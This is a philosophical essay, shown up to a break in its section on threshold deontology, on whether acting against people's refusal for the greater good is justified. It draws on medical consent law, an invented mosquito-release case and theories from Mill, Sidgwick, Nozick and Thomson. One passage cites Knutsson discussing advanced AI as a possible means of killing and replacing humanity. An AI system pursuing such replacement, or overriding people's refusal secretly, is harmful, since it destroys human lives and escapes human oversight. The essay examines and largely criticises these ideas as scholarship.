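# Overriding opposition for the greater good: when, if ever, it is justified to act without consent

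## What it means to override opposition

When, if ever, may people who are sure that a plan will do great good go ahead with it although others refuse? The question comes up in medicine, research, public works and the introduction of new technologies, wherever one party can change the lives of others without their cooperation. A government can flood a valley for a dam while the villagers are still objecting. A doctor can give a blood transfusion to a patient who has refused it on religious grounds. In both cases, the people who refuse may have grounds for complaint even if the people acting are right about the benefits.

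Current practice requires individual consent in some cases but not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts medical research with traffic rules. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". Yet governments change traffic rules in ways that affect how many people die on the roads, and hardly anyone thinks that each citizen must agree first. An account of when people may override opposition has to explain why both practices are right, or which one is a mistake.

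### Consent, refusal and override

When a person consents, she waives a claim and so makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong her. She has a claim against someone when that person owes it to her to do something or not to do it. The owner of a garden, for example, has a claim that her neighbours stay out. If she invites them in for the afternoon, she waives that claim for the afternoon, and their entry is not trespass. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, similarly describe consent to research as authorising acts that would otherwise violate the subject's rights, and note that giving someone an experimental drug without consent would normally be battery.

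Not every "yes" is valid consent. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) lists the conditions philosophers dispute, including how informed, free and competent a person must be, and whether a mental attitude is enough or she must express it outwardly. In medicine, consent requires some outward sign, though a patient who silently holds out her arm for an injection has usually given one.

Refusal is an expressed "no". A person can fail to consent without refusing, either because nobody asked her or because she was unconscious when someone had to decide. Doctors who treat an unconscious stranger often appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning consent the patient would have given if she could. That appeal is much harder to make about someone who has already said no.

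A person's refusal can also be binding when their consent would have been invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a competent adult who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. If he had agreed with so poor an understanding, his consent would have been defective, yet medical practice still forbids staff to force the surgery on him. The point is not settled, since some philosophers would allow forced care in similar cases. It matters well beyond hospitals because people who want to press on with a plan often argue that the objectors have not understood it, and a refusal may be binding even when that is true.

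To override objectors is to go ahead with a plan that will affect them even though they refuse it and have a claim that their refusal should count. That claim can amount to a veto, as it usually does with surgery, or to much less. A resident who votes against a new road, for example, has a claim to have her vote counted, but not to have the road dropped if she loses. Calling an act an override leaves open whether it is justified.

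### Overriding people and disappointing them

Not every action that someone opposes requires their consent. A baker needs nobody's permission to open a better shop across the street from an old one, even if the old baker objects, loses his customers and closes. But a surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, even to remove something that will otherwise kill the patient.

English judges distinguished early between causing someone a loss and doing him a legal wrong. In a 1410 case included in *Legal History*, Boston University School of Law's database of medieval law reports, two masters of the grammar school at Gloucester sued a man who had set up a rival school. Their fees had fallen from 40 or 24 pence a quarter for each child to 12, but the court awarded them nothing. One judge said it was virtuous and charitable for another qualified man to teach children. Another compared the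 masters to a miller whose neighbour builds a second mill, and spoke of damage without legal wrong. The chief justice also reasoned that teaching was a spiritual matter outside the court's power, so competition was not the only ground for the decision. Chief Justice Holt returned to the example of the two schools in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, a dispute about a pond for trapping wild ducks. Holt thought that a man who drew pupils away by opening a school did his rival no wrong, but that someone who maliciously damaged another man's trade, for example by frightening off his ducks, could be sued.

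John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment. Society gives the losers no right to be spared that disappointment, he wrote, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. His reason was that mankind does better on the whole when people are not deterred from pursuing their aims by the disappointment this causes others.

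Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), similarly argued from rights that being affected by a decision, even badly, does not by itself give anyone a right to help make it. If four men propose marriage to one woman, her choice will shape all of their lives, but nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on it. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini considered retiring, musicians whose orchestra depended on his name stood to lose good jobs, but the decision was his. People who have borrowed a bus for a year and built their lives around it get no say in what the owner does with it when he comes home. Nozick added that the person who decides may still have to consider the effects on others.

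He also made a stronger claim. He doubted that, once we exclude decisions that other people are entitled to make and acts that violate someone's rights, any decisions are left for which we could even ask whether those affected should have a say. This is less convincing. In each of his examples, what is at stake clearly belongs to someone: her hand, his career, the man's bus. But in many of the hardest cases it belongs to nobody, like the air over a town or the insects in it, and the dispute is about whether the residents are entitled to a say.

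A surgeon who operates on a patient after she has refused overrides her opposition. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), the Court of Appeals of New York considered the case of Mary Schloendorff, who had entered the hospital with a stomach disorder. After the doctors found a lump, she agreed to an examination under ether but, by her own account, told the house physician, the night nurse and the doctor who gave her the gas that there must be no operation. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. The court held that the wrong she described was trespass rather than negligence, because an adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". By that reasoning, the surgeons would have wronged her even if the operation had gone perfectly. The court made an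 exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the doctors must operate before anyone can obtain consent.

She still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the surgeons were not its servants. The doctors denied her story, and the judges took it as true only for the purposes of the appeal, so the case is better evidence of the rule the court announced than of what happened on the ward. According to *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), scholars have questioned the case's status as a symbol of patients' self-determination, and newly found records suggest yet another reading of it.

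The patient's case differs from the baker's because the nurse who holds the patient down for a routine blood sample acts on something the patient has a claim over, the patient's own body. The competitor does not act on anything the baker has a claim over, even though a ruined baker may suffer far more than the patient.

### Four questions that sort the cases

An argument for overriding opposition may work in one case and fail in another, depending on who benefits, what the objectors lose, who acts, and whether anyone can undo the act.

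An override that benefits the objectors is paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good. A doctor who forces a transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness to save her life is, in the simple case, acting only for the patient, and he has to explain why he knows better than she does what is good for her. If researchers conscript people into a risky trial of a promising drug because no one will volunteer, the benefit goes to future patients, and the researchers have to explain why some people should carry a risk for others. Many real plans are meant to benefit both the objectors and other people.

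People whose objections are overridden may lose control over their bodies or property, some of their safety, or their say in the decision, and each loss can be greater or smaller. Looking at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk and performing a testicular examination can both check for cancer, and neither is dangerous, but doing the second without consent is a serious violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a full consent procedure is more necessary when an intervention is riskier, affects a person's life more, depends more on contested values, or touches a more private part of the body. People can lose some of their safety without ever coming to harm, and villagers whose officials cancel a vote have lost their say even if they then get the result they would have voted for.

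Many people accept a ban on smoking in bars, knowing that it adds to the stigma of smoking and pushes smokers to quit, but most would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell to get him to quit. Part of the difference may be who is acting. *The Scope of Consent* draws a related distinction between an individual's consent and the "building consent" that an official grants using a power that belongs to her office, which she could not use as a private person. A private group does not gain a ministry's powers by being as well informed as the ministry. Even a public body may lack legitimacy (permission to make and enforce the decision) or authority (the power to create a duty to obey it).

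Overriding opposition also differs in whether it can be undone. A council can repeal a speed limit next year, and a volunteer in a medical trial may withdraw at any point. Perhaps nobody can validly consent to a trial they cannot leave. If so, an experiment that unwilling people cannot leave needs much more defence than one they can.

### An invented island

In an invented case, an island has 10,000 residents and a disease that kills 10 of them a year. Scientists can release modified mosquitoes meant to end the disease, but they cannot confine the insects to one part of the island. They ask the residents for consent, and 3,000 refuse. If the scientists go ahead, there is a 95% chance that the disease ends at once and nobody else dies from it or from the release over the next ten years. There is a 5% chance that the disease continues as before and the release kills 40 more people in that time.

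Without the release, the disease kills 10 × 10 = 100 people in ten years. With it, the expected number of deaths is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (100 + 40) = 7.

In version A everyone on the island is exposed to both dangers, the disease and the release. In version B the objectors live where the disease does not reach, and they bear the whole risk of the release: 0.05 × 40 = 2 expected deaths among 3,000 people. The other 5 expected deaths fall on the 7,000 residents who live with the disease. The average risk of death over the ten years is then:

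| | No release | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, any resident | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,430 |
| Version B, a resident who does not object | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Version B, an objector | none | 1 in 1,500 |

The total is 7 expected deaths in both versions, and after the release everyone runs about the same risk. The versions differ in how much risk the objectors faced before the release. In version A the release makes each of them much safer, so the team could say that it acts partly for their good, which it can't say in version B. In both, the objectors lose some control over their own safety, and no one can recall the insects. Neither version specifies whether the team works for a private foundation or for the island's government.

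Kolopack and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind. In 2016, "No Consent" signs went up in Key Haven, Florida, before a planned trial of genetically modified mosquitoes to fight the Zika virus. Almost 170,000 people signed a petition against the trial, and a countywide ballot produced conflicting votes that stalled the decision. Some residents argued that releasing the mosquitoes without their informed consent would violate their human rights. Kolopack and colleagues disagree, arguing that researchers need a person's consent to draw her blood, question her, or record her home as a release site, but that living nearby does not make her a research subject. Most such releases use male mosquitoes, which do not bite and work by competing with wild males for mates.

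Target Malaria, a group developing mosquitoes of this general kind, has given the more practical reason that it could not feasibly obtain consent from every person affected. Moloo (2018), a critic of the project, replied that whatever makes universal consent so hard to get also makes it essential. Difficulty in asking everyone may excuse a failure to ask, but it doesn't show that people who have already refused have no claim. The argument about research subjects is stronger, but it concerns the rules of research ethics, and Kolopack and colleagues themselves treat fair and legitimate authorisation of a release as a further question. The release on the island may also kill people. That is enough to give the objectors a claim that their refusal should count for something, and so to make the release an override. The main answers differ on how much it should count.

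### Three families of answers

The consequentialist answer is that overriding people is right when its expected results are better overall than those of any alternative. Those results include the objectors' fear and anger and any later loss of trust, as well as the lives saved.

According to the rights-based answer, people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for the sake of a better result. Some who give this answer treat the limits as absolute. Others accept a threshold, so that one may infringe a right if doing so prevents enough harm.

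The procedural answer is to ask whether the decision came from a process entitled to settle the matter. *Community engagement and field trials of genetically modified insects and animals*, for example, proposes community advisory boards and deliberative forums for real releases, and accepts that the outcome may go against what some residents want.

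## The consequentialist answer: opposition as one cost among others

The consequentialist case for overriding people has three steps:

1. The right act is the one with the best expected outcome.
2. A refusal counts only through the effects of ignoring it, or as one good among others.
3. So a large enough benefit outweighs any refusal.

Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total well-being, are the best-known consequentialists, but the argument also works with other accounts of what is good.

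### Testing the three steps

McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, use the name "direct-act consequentialism" for the view behind the first step. They illustrate why it has to judge acts by their expected outcomes. One act is sure to produce 9 units of good, and another has an even chance of producing 10 or nothing. The gamble could produce the best result, but its expected value is only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so a sensible consequentialist takes the 9. People who want to override others therefore can't justify doing so by pointing to the best thing that might happen.

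The first step also assumes that only the value of outcomes decides what is right. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected that this treats my neighbours only as people I might benefit, when I may also have made them a promise or owe them a debt. If the scientists on the invented island had promised to release no mosquitoes without agreement, Ross would say that they owed it to the islanders to keep their word, even if breaking it did slightly more good. McNaughton and Rawling side with Ross. They admit that they can't derive his view from anything more basic, but reply that consequentialists can't derive theirs either. That seems right, so neither side can settle the matter by asking the other for a proof.

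The second step has a narrow and a wide reading. On the narrow reading, ignoring a refusal is bad only because of what follows, such as anger or fear. This implies that the surgeons who operated on Mary Schloendorff against her wishes would have done nothing wrong if she had never found out and had come to no harm, which few people believe. On the wide reading, respect for a person's refusal is good in itself, so the surgeons would have destroyed some of that good even if she had never found out.

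The wide reading still doesn't give anyone a firm claim. McNaughton and Rawling describe a "consequentialist vacuum cleaner" that can suck up any value a critic proposes. If disrespect is bad, then two cases are worse than one, and I should treat one person disrespectfully whenever that is the only way to stop two others from being treated that way. A health ministry would have to take blood by force from one village if this prevented a rival group from doing the same to two. Anyone who thinks the first village still has a complaint against the ministry rejects the second step on both readings.

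The conclusion follows only if refusals have limited weight. A consequentialist could avoid it by ranking any override as worse than any number of deaths. But then a single refusal that someone was entitled to make would block any vaccination campaign or flood barrier, and the ranking would not help us choose when every option overrides somebody. Most consequentialists give refusals limited weight instead. Some of them, called satisficers, require people only to do enough good, not the most they can. On their view, people may have no duty to override objectors, but they are still permitted to.

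### The island, with the costs of opposition added

On the island, the release cuts the expected deaths over ten years from 100 to 7, saving 93 expected lives. The scientists put the chance of failure at 5%, but the release would still be the better bet if they had badly underestimated it. With a chance of failure *p*, the expected deaths are *p* × (100 + 40), which reaches 100 only when *p* = 100/140, or about 71%.

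A consequentialist who only adds up lives has no reason to treat version B differently, even though the disease does not threaten the objectors there and they take on a risk purely for others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, objected that maximising the total is not the only way to combine what different people want. But giving priority to the worse off, a common alternative, does not help these objectors, because they are the safest people on the island before the release.

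So far the sum includes only deaths from the disease and the release. A careful calculation also includes the effects of overriding 3,000 people. The table shows how large each effect would have to be to cancel the whole gain on its own. Its figures are based on an assumed 40 years of life lost per death and 80 deaths a year among islanders from other causes.

| Effect of the override | Size at which it cancels the gain |
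|---|---|
| Frustrated wishes | As bad for each objector as losing 15 months of life |
| Fear | As bad for each of the 10,000 residents as losing four and a half months |
| Resistance | Clashes or sabotage kill 93 people |
| Enforcement | Guards and trials use up money that would have saved 93 lives |
| Lost trust | People avoid clinics, and deaths from other causes rise by 12% |
| Precedent | Other teams copy the override and cost 93 lives elsewhere |

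Frustration alone is unlikely to reverse the verdict. Some objectors may regard the release as a desecration of their home, but it is hard to believe that the average objector suffers as much as someone who loses more than a year of life. Lost trust is a more serious threat where doctors depend on people coming to them willingly. The effects of setting a precedent could be larger than either, since they aren't limited by the size of the island, though a successful release could also encourage other good ones. These effects also add up, and five of them, each as bad as 19 deaths, would be enough to reverse the verdict.

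The objectors may also know something that the scientists don't. The refusal of 3,000 people is weak evidence by itself that the release will fail, because people refuse for many reasons. It would raise the chance of failure from 5% to 71% only if refusal on that scale were about 48 times as likely when the release was going to fail as when it was going to work. A specific fact could be much stronger evidence. For example, fishermen might know that the swamps flood in a way the scientists' model leaves out. If this raised the chance of failure to 20% and the deaths from a failed release to 400, the expected deaths would be 0.2 × (100 + 400) = 100, and the release would no longer have an expected gain.

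These comparisons set the release against doing nothing, but the first step requires comparing it with every alternative, including waiting. Suppose the scientists spend a year on a study that will show for certain whether the release would fail. Ten people die of the disease in that year, and another 90 die if the study shows that the release would fail, so the expected death toll is 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14.5, compared with 7 for releasing now. The study becomes the better choice if a failed release would kill more than 190 people, but the release is worse than doing nothing only if a failure would kill more than 1,900.

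Spending a year winning the objectors over, without learning anything new, would result in 9.5 expected deaths. The delay is justified if it succeeds and if overriding the objectors would have been as bad for each of them as losing about six and a half weeks of life. So the harm of acting against opposition can justify delay even when it is far too small to justify giving up, and a consequentialist who compares only going ahead with giving up makes a mistake by leaving out delay.

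### Mill, rules and two levels of thinking

Many consequentialists doubt that people should weigh opposition against benefits case by case. Mill, an early example, argued in *On Liberty* that societies do better when they leave dissenters free, and he based this on utility without appealing to independent rights. A suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear their own view challenged forget why they hold it. Others can also learn from people who try unusual ways of living. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly, since it judges by its own tastes. This is part of his case for the principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

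In the island case, Mill's argument supports hearing the objectors more than it supports giving them a veto. He thought we may act on an opinion only if others have had full freedom to refute it, so scientists who silenced their critics would lose their grounds for confidence. But he also accepted that people must act on their best judgement once the critics have had their chance. His defence of liberty in purely personal conduct doesn't support a veto either, because the spread of a disease by mosquitoes affects other people.

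Rule consequentialists judge an act by a set of rules, and judge the rules by the results of people generally accepting them. Bishop Berkeley wrote in 1712 that we should frame the rule for the good of mankind but shape our practice "immediately by the rule". Whether Mill was a rule consequentialist is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*. For a rule consequentialist, saving 93 lives would not be enough to justify this release. The scientists have to ask what would happen if everyone accepted a rule letting any confident team release organisms over other people's refusal. Some teams would be wrong, and the most optimistic would tend to act first.

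Critics reply that this is incoherent. As *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* presents the problem, rule consequentialists justify their rules by the good they do, yet sometimes require an act that does less good than breaking the rule would. Critics ask why anyone who cares about the good should obey the rule in such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* calls this complaint "rule worship" and also lists the opposite one, that the theory collapses into act utilitarianism. It would collapse if the rule consequentialist added an exception for every case in which breaking the rule did more good.

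The usual reply is that people make predictable mistakes about which cases are exceptions. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) lists the familiar reasons why people who tried to maximise happiness in every decision would probably produce less of it. They would spend too long calculating, fail to foresee the results, and sometimes deceive themselves. His example of self-deception is someone who cheats on his taxes to buy a huge television and tells himself that he is stimulating the economy.

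Suppose that 100 teams are each sure that overriding some objectors will save 10 lives. Eighty are right and save 800 people, but the other 20 are wrong and each cause 50 deaths, or 1,000 in total. A flat ban on overriding objectors would have prevented a net loss of 200 lives, though every team would have called its own case an exception. With these stakes, confident teams would have to be right more than five times in six for letting them all act to save more lives than it lost.

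This reply supports a check on the teams more strongly than it supports a ban. If independent reviewers stopped 15 of the 20 harmful projects and mistakenly stopped 10 of the 80 good ones, the remaining 75 would save 700 lives and lose 250, for a net gain of 450. The reply also doesn't apply when someone really does know that breaking the rule is best. Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, has an answer that does not depend on people misjudging this. He defends rule consequentialism on the grounds that it fits our considered moral judgements, without assuming a general duty to produce the most good. That removes the inconsistency, but the theory then loses much of its appeal for anyone who became a consequentialist because only results seemed to matter.

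Hooker also allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* discusses whether that clause is too vague. People on the island would certainly argue about whether a hundred deaths in ten years, in a population of 10,000, is a disaster, and those who want to go ahead have a strong reason to call it one.

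Hare, an Oxford philosopher and utilitarian, divided moral thinking into two levels, which he discussed in a 1978 lecture, *Moral Conflicts*. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and not harming others, without working out the results each time. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians, both to choose those principles and to decide hard cases. In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) explains that Hare would have us move to the critical level when the principles conflict or when we have none available. Hare also allowed for cases so unusual that the ordinary principles may not fit them.

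McDonough objects that everyday principles conflict far more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to think as utilitarians much of the time. This is a particular problem for anyone who hopes that Hare's two levels of thinking will protect objectors, because a plan to save lives against people's will inherently sets two principles against each other, and a new technology is a highly unusual case. Hare's approach therefore protects objectors better against casual overrides than against large ones, where planners would start to calculate consequences.

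### Doing it secretly

Most of the costs in the table arise only if people find out. Scientists who released the mosquitoes at night, after the islanders had refused, would face no resistance, need no guards and set no precedent. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, secrecy would reduce the expected costs unless discovery made them at least ten times as large as an open release would. So a consequentialist who opposes an open override because it would anger people may have a reason to carry it out in secret.

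The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this kind of conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought a few exceptional people might do more good by following subtler rules than everyone else follows. If the public learned of these rules, however, it might apply them badly and lose respect for ordinary morality, which would do more harm than good. He concluded that it may be right to do something with "comparative secrecy" that would be wrong to do openly, and that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. He knew that ordinary people would reject this, and thought there were good utilitarian reasons for them to do so. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* pairs his text with a milder use of the idea by Peter Singer, who agreed that if preaching a very demanding duty to the poor made people give less, we ought to preach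 a less demanding one.

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into a class that uses the theory and a class that merely lives by the rules, and that it leaves out the value of a society being open about how it runs itself. He thought Hare had only moved this division inside each person. A Hare-style utilitarian has to be loyal to her friends in daily life and then, when she reflects calmly, regard that loyalty as a useful device. Williams doubted that anyone could keep these two attitudes apart without some deliberate forgetting.

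De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick against Williams. They argue that if results are what matter, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend in public, though they accept that there are usually strong reasons for openness. Eggleston reaches a similar view by examining the "publicity condition", which requires that people be able to accept a moral theory openly. In the version associated with John Rawls, everyone must be able to accept the theory and acknowledge it to everyone else. Eggleston argues that even the most plausible version of the condition begs the question against utilitarians and is too demanding.

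Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, keeps the condition that moral rules must be fit for people to teach, acknowledge and use in justifying themselves to each other. Without it, he points out, an act could be right even though others ought to blame and punish the person who did it. On the island, the scientists could then be right to release the mosquitoes secretly, and the court could also be right to imprison them.

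Eggleston may be correct that a moral theory can be true even if most people would do better not to believe it, though that doesn't help the scientists' case much. Secrecy avoids the cost of people's anger, but it also means the scientists don't hear from the fishermen who know about the swamps or the reviewers who might have caught the mistake. People who act in secret rely entirely on their own estimate of the consequences, and the main consequentialist reason for having rules was that such estimates can be wrong.

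### Replacing everyone with happier people

The argument for overriding people can apply even when everybody refuses. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) discusses a familiar objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. The objection is that negative utilitarians would have to approve of painlessly killing every being that can suffer. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, have a similar problem. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, slightly increasing total well-being. On the traditional view, this would be right even if the people killed were living in a paradise without any suffering. Dale Jamieson set out this "replacement argument" in 1984, and Knutsson notes that philosophers have barely mentioned it since.

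Resistance, lost trust and anger count for little against replacing the objectors on the island, because nobody would be left to resist, lose trust or be angry. The remaining objection is that the islanders wanted to live. Suppose the 10,000 islanders each have 40 good years ahead of them, and someone could replace them with 10,000 newcomers who would each have 50. The total would rise by 100,000 good years, so each islander's frustrated wish to live would have to count for more than 10 good years to outweigh the gain. With 20,000 newcomers, it would have to count for more than 60. Whatever finite weight a consequentialist gives to the islanders' refusals, a large enough number of newcomers would outweigh it.

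Knutsson considers three replies. In one, a utilitarian accepts the conclusion and tries to make it less shocking. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, but Knutsson does not know of him defending killing, and Tännsjö may only be describing a gradual, peaceful change.

Utilitarians can also say that such a killing would never be the best option in real life, because others would resist, the attempt might fail, and there are strong tactical reasons to compromise with what other people want. Knutsson, who discusses advanced AI as one possible means, finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach would be best for a traditional utilitarian, because a failure could destroy vast amounts of future happiness. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement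 thought*, adds that sparing the people now alive would sacrifice almost nothing if their successors had billions of galaxies to fill. In the same thread, Knutsson asks about a totalitarian leader who already dominates everyone else and has the technology to replace them. Utilitarians can reply that such a case is improbable, but they must still accept that the killing would be right if it arose.

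The third reply is that a good utilitarian would train herself never to consider such an act. Knutsson answers that this changes how people should think but not which act is right. He adds that it might be best for at least one person, such as a president or a dictator, to be ready to kill when enough is at stake, and that a utilitarian would be expected to calculate when the stakes are so enormous. Such training seems to me too weak a barrier for a rule that is supposed to hold even when a whole population refuses.

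Some forms of consequentialism avoid the conclusion, but each has a drawback. In one form, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. *It's good to create happy people*, an essay that rejects this view, explains its appeal: creating a person who would otherwise never have existed does not make her better off, so creating her is neutral. Killing the islanders is then bad for them, and the newcomers' happiness doesn't make up for it. But by the same reasoning, creating someone whose life is pure misery would be neutral too. If the consequentialist instead counts new people's misery but not their happiness, then having an ordinary child, who will suffer at times, is bad.

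Negative utilitarians can reject killing people merely to create more happiness, but they have to approve of killing people if it would reduce suffering, even when nobody replaces the dead. Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, thinks that killing to prevent something worse is less objectionable than killing to add happiness, but the victims' refusal does not rule out either kind of killing.

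Rule consequentialists can forbid replacement because a society that accepted a rule allowing it would live in terror. But they must then say that the killing is wrong even when it would produce the best outcome, which raises the incoherence objection again. They must also word their exception for disasters so that forgoing a much happier world does not count as a disaster.

Another response is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting, so that each person must treat killing someone herself as worse than several killings by others. This can rule out replacement if her own killings are given enough weight, but it gives up the impersonal ranking the argument started from. McNaughton and Rawling decline to call such theories "consequentialism".

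## The rights-based answer: limits on what may be done for a better result

Philosophers who give the rights-based answer agree that a better result alone does not justify overriding someone. They disagree about why, and about whether saving a very large number of lives could ever justify it.

### Side constraints and separate persons

Robert Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by claiming that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought these rights exist before any government or social contract and so limit officials as well as private people.

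Robert Nozick called rights side constraints, or limits on how people may pursue any goal. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will kill several people unless the police punish somebody, and the police could frame an innocent man. An official who wanted to minimise rights violations would frame him, but one who treated the man's rights as a constraint would refuse.

Nozick's argument for side constraints starts from the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly give something up now for a greater benefit later. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to his work, gives the example of skipping a party to study for an important exam. The same student misses the party and passes the exam. Nozick denied that a society can make this kind of trade, because it isn't a separate being that experiences both the loss and the gain. If others sacrifice one of its members, he is harmed for their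 benefit. The number of people who want the sacrifice doesn't matter, because if Smith may not violate Jones's rights, neither may a crowd that includes Smith.

The argument supports a complaint by the person who is harmed, since a larger total does not compensate him. It less clearly shows that nobody may ever impose such a harm, because the people whom a rescuer leaves to die are separate persons too, and each loses the only life he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that Nozick himself acknowledged, perhaps inconsistently with his argument, that there are moral catastrophes.

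### The trolley and the surgeon

Most people accept harming one person to save five in some cases but not in others. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compares two cases. In the first, which she takes from Philippa Foot, a trolley's brakes fail as it runs towards five workmen. The driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Everybody Thomson asked thought that the driver may turn the trolley. In the second case, called Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. The surgeon asks a healthy young man with the right blood type, who has come in for a check-up, to give up his organs. He sympathises but refuses. Everybody she asked thought that the surgeon must not operate anyway.

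The young man refuses, whereas nobody asks the workman, but that doesn't explain the difference. Few people would let the surgeon cut up a sleeping patient who hadn't been asked. And if the workman shouted "no", few people would probably conclude that the driver must run over the other five.

Foot's explanation is that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The surgeon must choose between killing and letting die, while the driver will kill somebody either way. Thomson tests this by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch, who lets five people die if he does nothing and kills one if he throws the switch. She thinks he is permitted to throw it, so killing one can't always be worse than letting five die.

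Another explanation is that the surgeon harms the young man as a means, while the workman's death is only a side effect. If the young man vanished, the surgeon could save nobody. If the workman vanished, the bystander could still save all five. Some theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, start from this idea and make the basic right a right against others using one's body, labour or talents without one's consent. Thomson uses several more cases to test it:

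| Case | How the agent saves the five | Would it work without the one? | Does it redirect an existing threat? | Thomson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turns the trolley onto a side track | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| Transplant | Takes the young man's organs | No | No | Wrong |
| Loop | Turns the trolley onto a side track that circles back to the five, where one man's body stops it | No | Yes | Permissible |
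| Hospital | Makes a gas that saves them but releases lethal fumes into another patient's room | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Footbridge | Pushes a heavy man into the trolley's path | No | Yes | Wrong |

Loop and Hospital both count against the means explanation. In Loop the bystander needs the one man's body to stop the trolley, yet Thomson can't believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. Someone who trusts the means explanation could reject her verdict, and she admits that some people feel more uneasy about Loop. Hospital is harder to dismiss, because making the gas still seems wrong even though nobody uses the other patient, whose death would be purely a side effect.

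Thomson proposes that we may redirect a threat from five people to one person if the means we use don't themselves infringe a serious right of that person. This doesn't cover making the gas, which creates a new threat, or pushing the man off the footbridge, which redirects an existing threat but would infringe his rights even if he landed unhurt. Minor infringements may be acceptable. People told Thomson that the bystander could take the workman's nail file without permission if he needed it to work the switch.

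Thomson thought a promise could matter more. In one version, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on an unused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come down it. She thought it was clear that the mayor may not turn the trolley onto a picnicker, and was surprised that some people disagreed.

Her proposal fits the cases better than the means explanation does, but explains them less well. She admits that it isn't clear to her why redirecting a threat should be special. The means explanation at least identifies something the young man could object to, so it may still help explain why some killings are harder to justify than others.

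### Infringing a right without violating it

Thomson thinks the workman may have been wronged even if the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley, because the workman did not offer his life for the other five. In her words, "the bystander volunteered it for him".

Acting against a right infringes it, but violates it only if the act lacks sufficient justification. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, takes this distinction from Thomson and illustrates it with a hiker whose life is threatened by an unexpected blizzard. She finds someone else's locked cabin, breaks a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is justified in doing this but still infringes the owner's rights.

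One could also say that the owner's right always contained an exception for blizzards. But then a full statement of any right would have to list every exception. Feinberg estimates that the list for the right to life would fill a book, and that people would split into "a hundred quarreling sects" over it. Alternatively, one could say that the owner has only a claim to keep people out, which normally amounts to a right but in the storm gives way to the hiker's stronger claim.

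One reason to prefer Feinberg's description is that it better explains what the hiker should do after the storm. Most people would expect her to pay for the window, the food and the furniture. That is hard to explain if the owner had no right against her during the blizzard, since she would owe nothing to a neighbour whose furniture the wind had destroyed. She also owes him an explanation, because he is entitled to know whether she had no choice. An apology is more debatable, since she did nothing she should have avoided, but she can say she is sorry for what she did to his property without admitting that she was wrong to do it.

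The owner in Feinberg's case never refused. Suppose he had nailed a notice to the door forbidding anyone to enter in any weather. Breaking in would then override his refusal, and most people would probably still think the hiker may do it. They would be much less likely to accept it if the owner were inside and had only enough firewood to keep himself alive. In Feinberg's case, she takes property that she can replace. The bystander, by contrast, can pay the workman's family and explain himself to them, but he can't compensate the workman.

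### How many lives are enough

If people may sometimes infringe even a serious right, it matters how much good is enough to justify doing so. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) examines the legal philosopher Michael Moore's answer, from an article on torture. Moore held that we may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that this becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when it would save enough people. This view is called threshold deontology. "Deontology" covers theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

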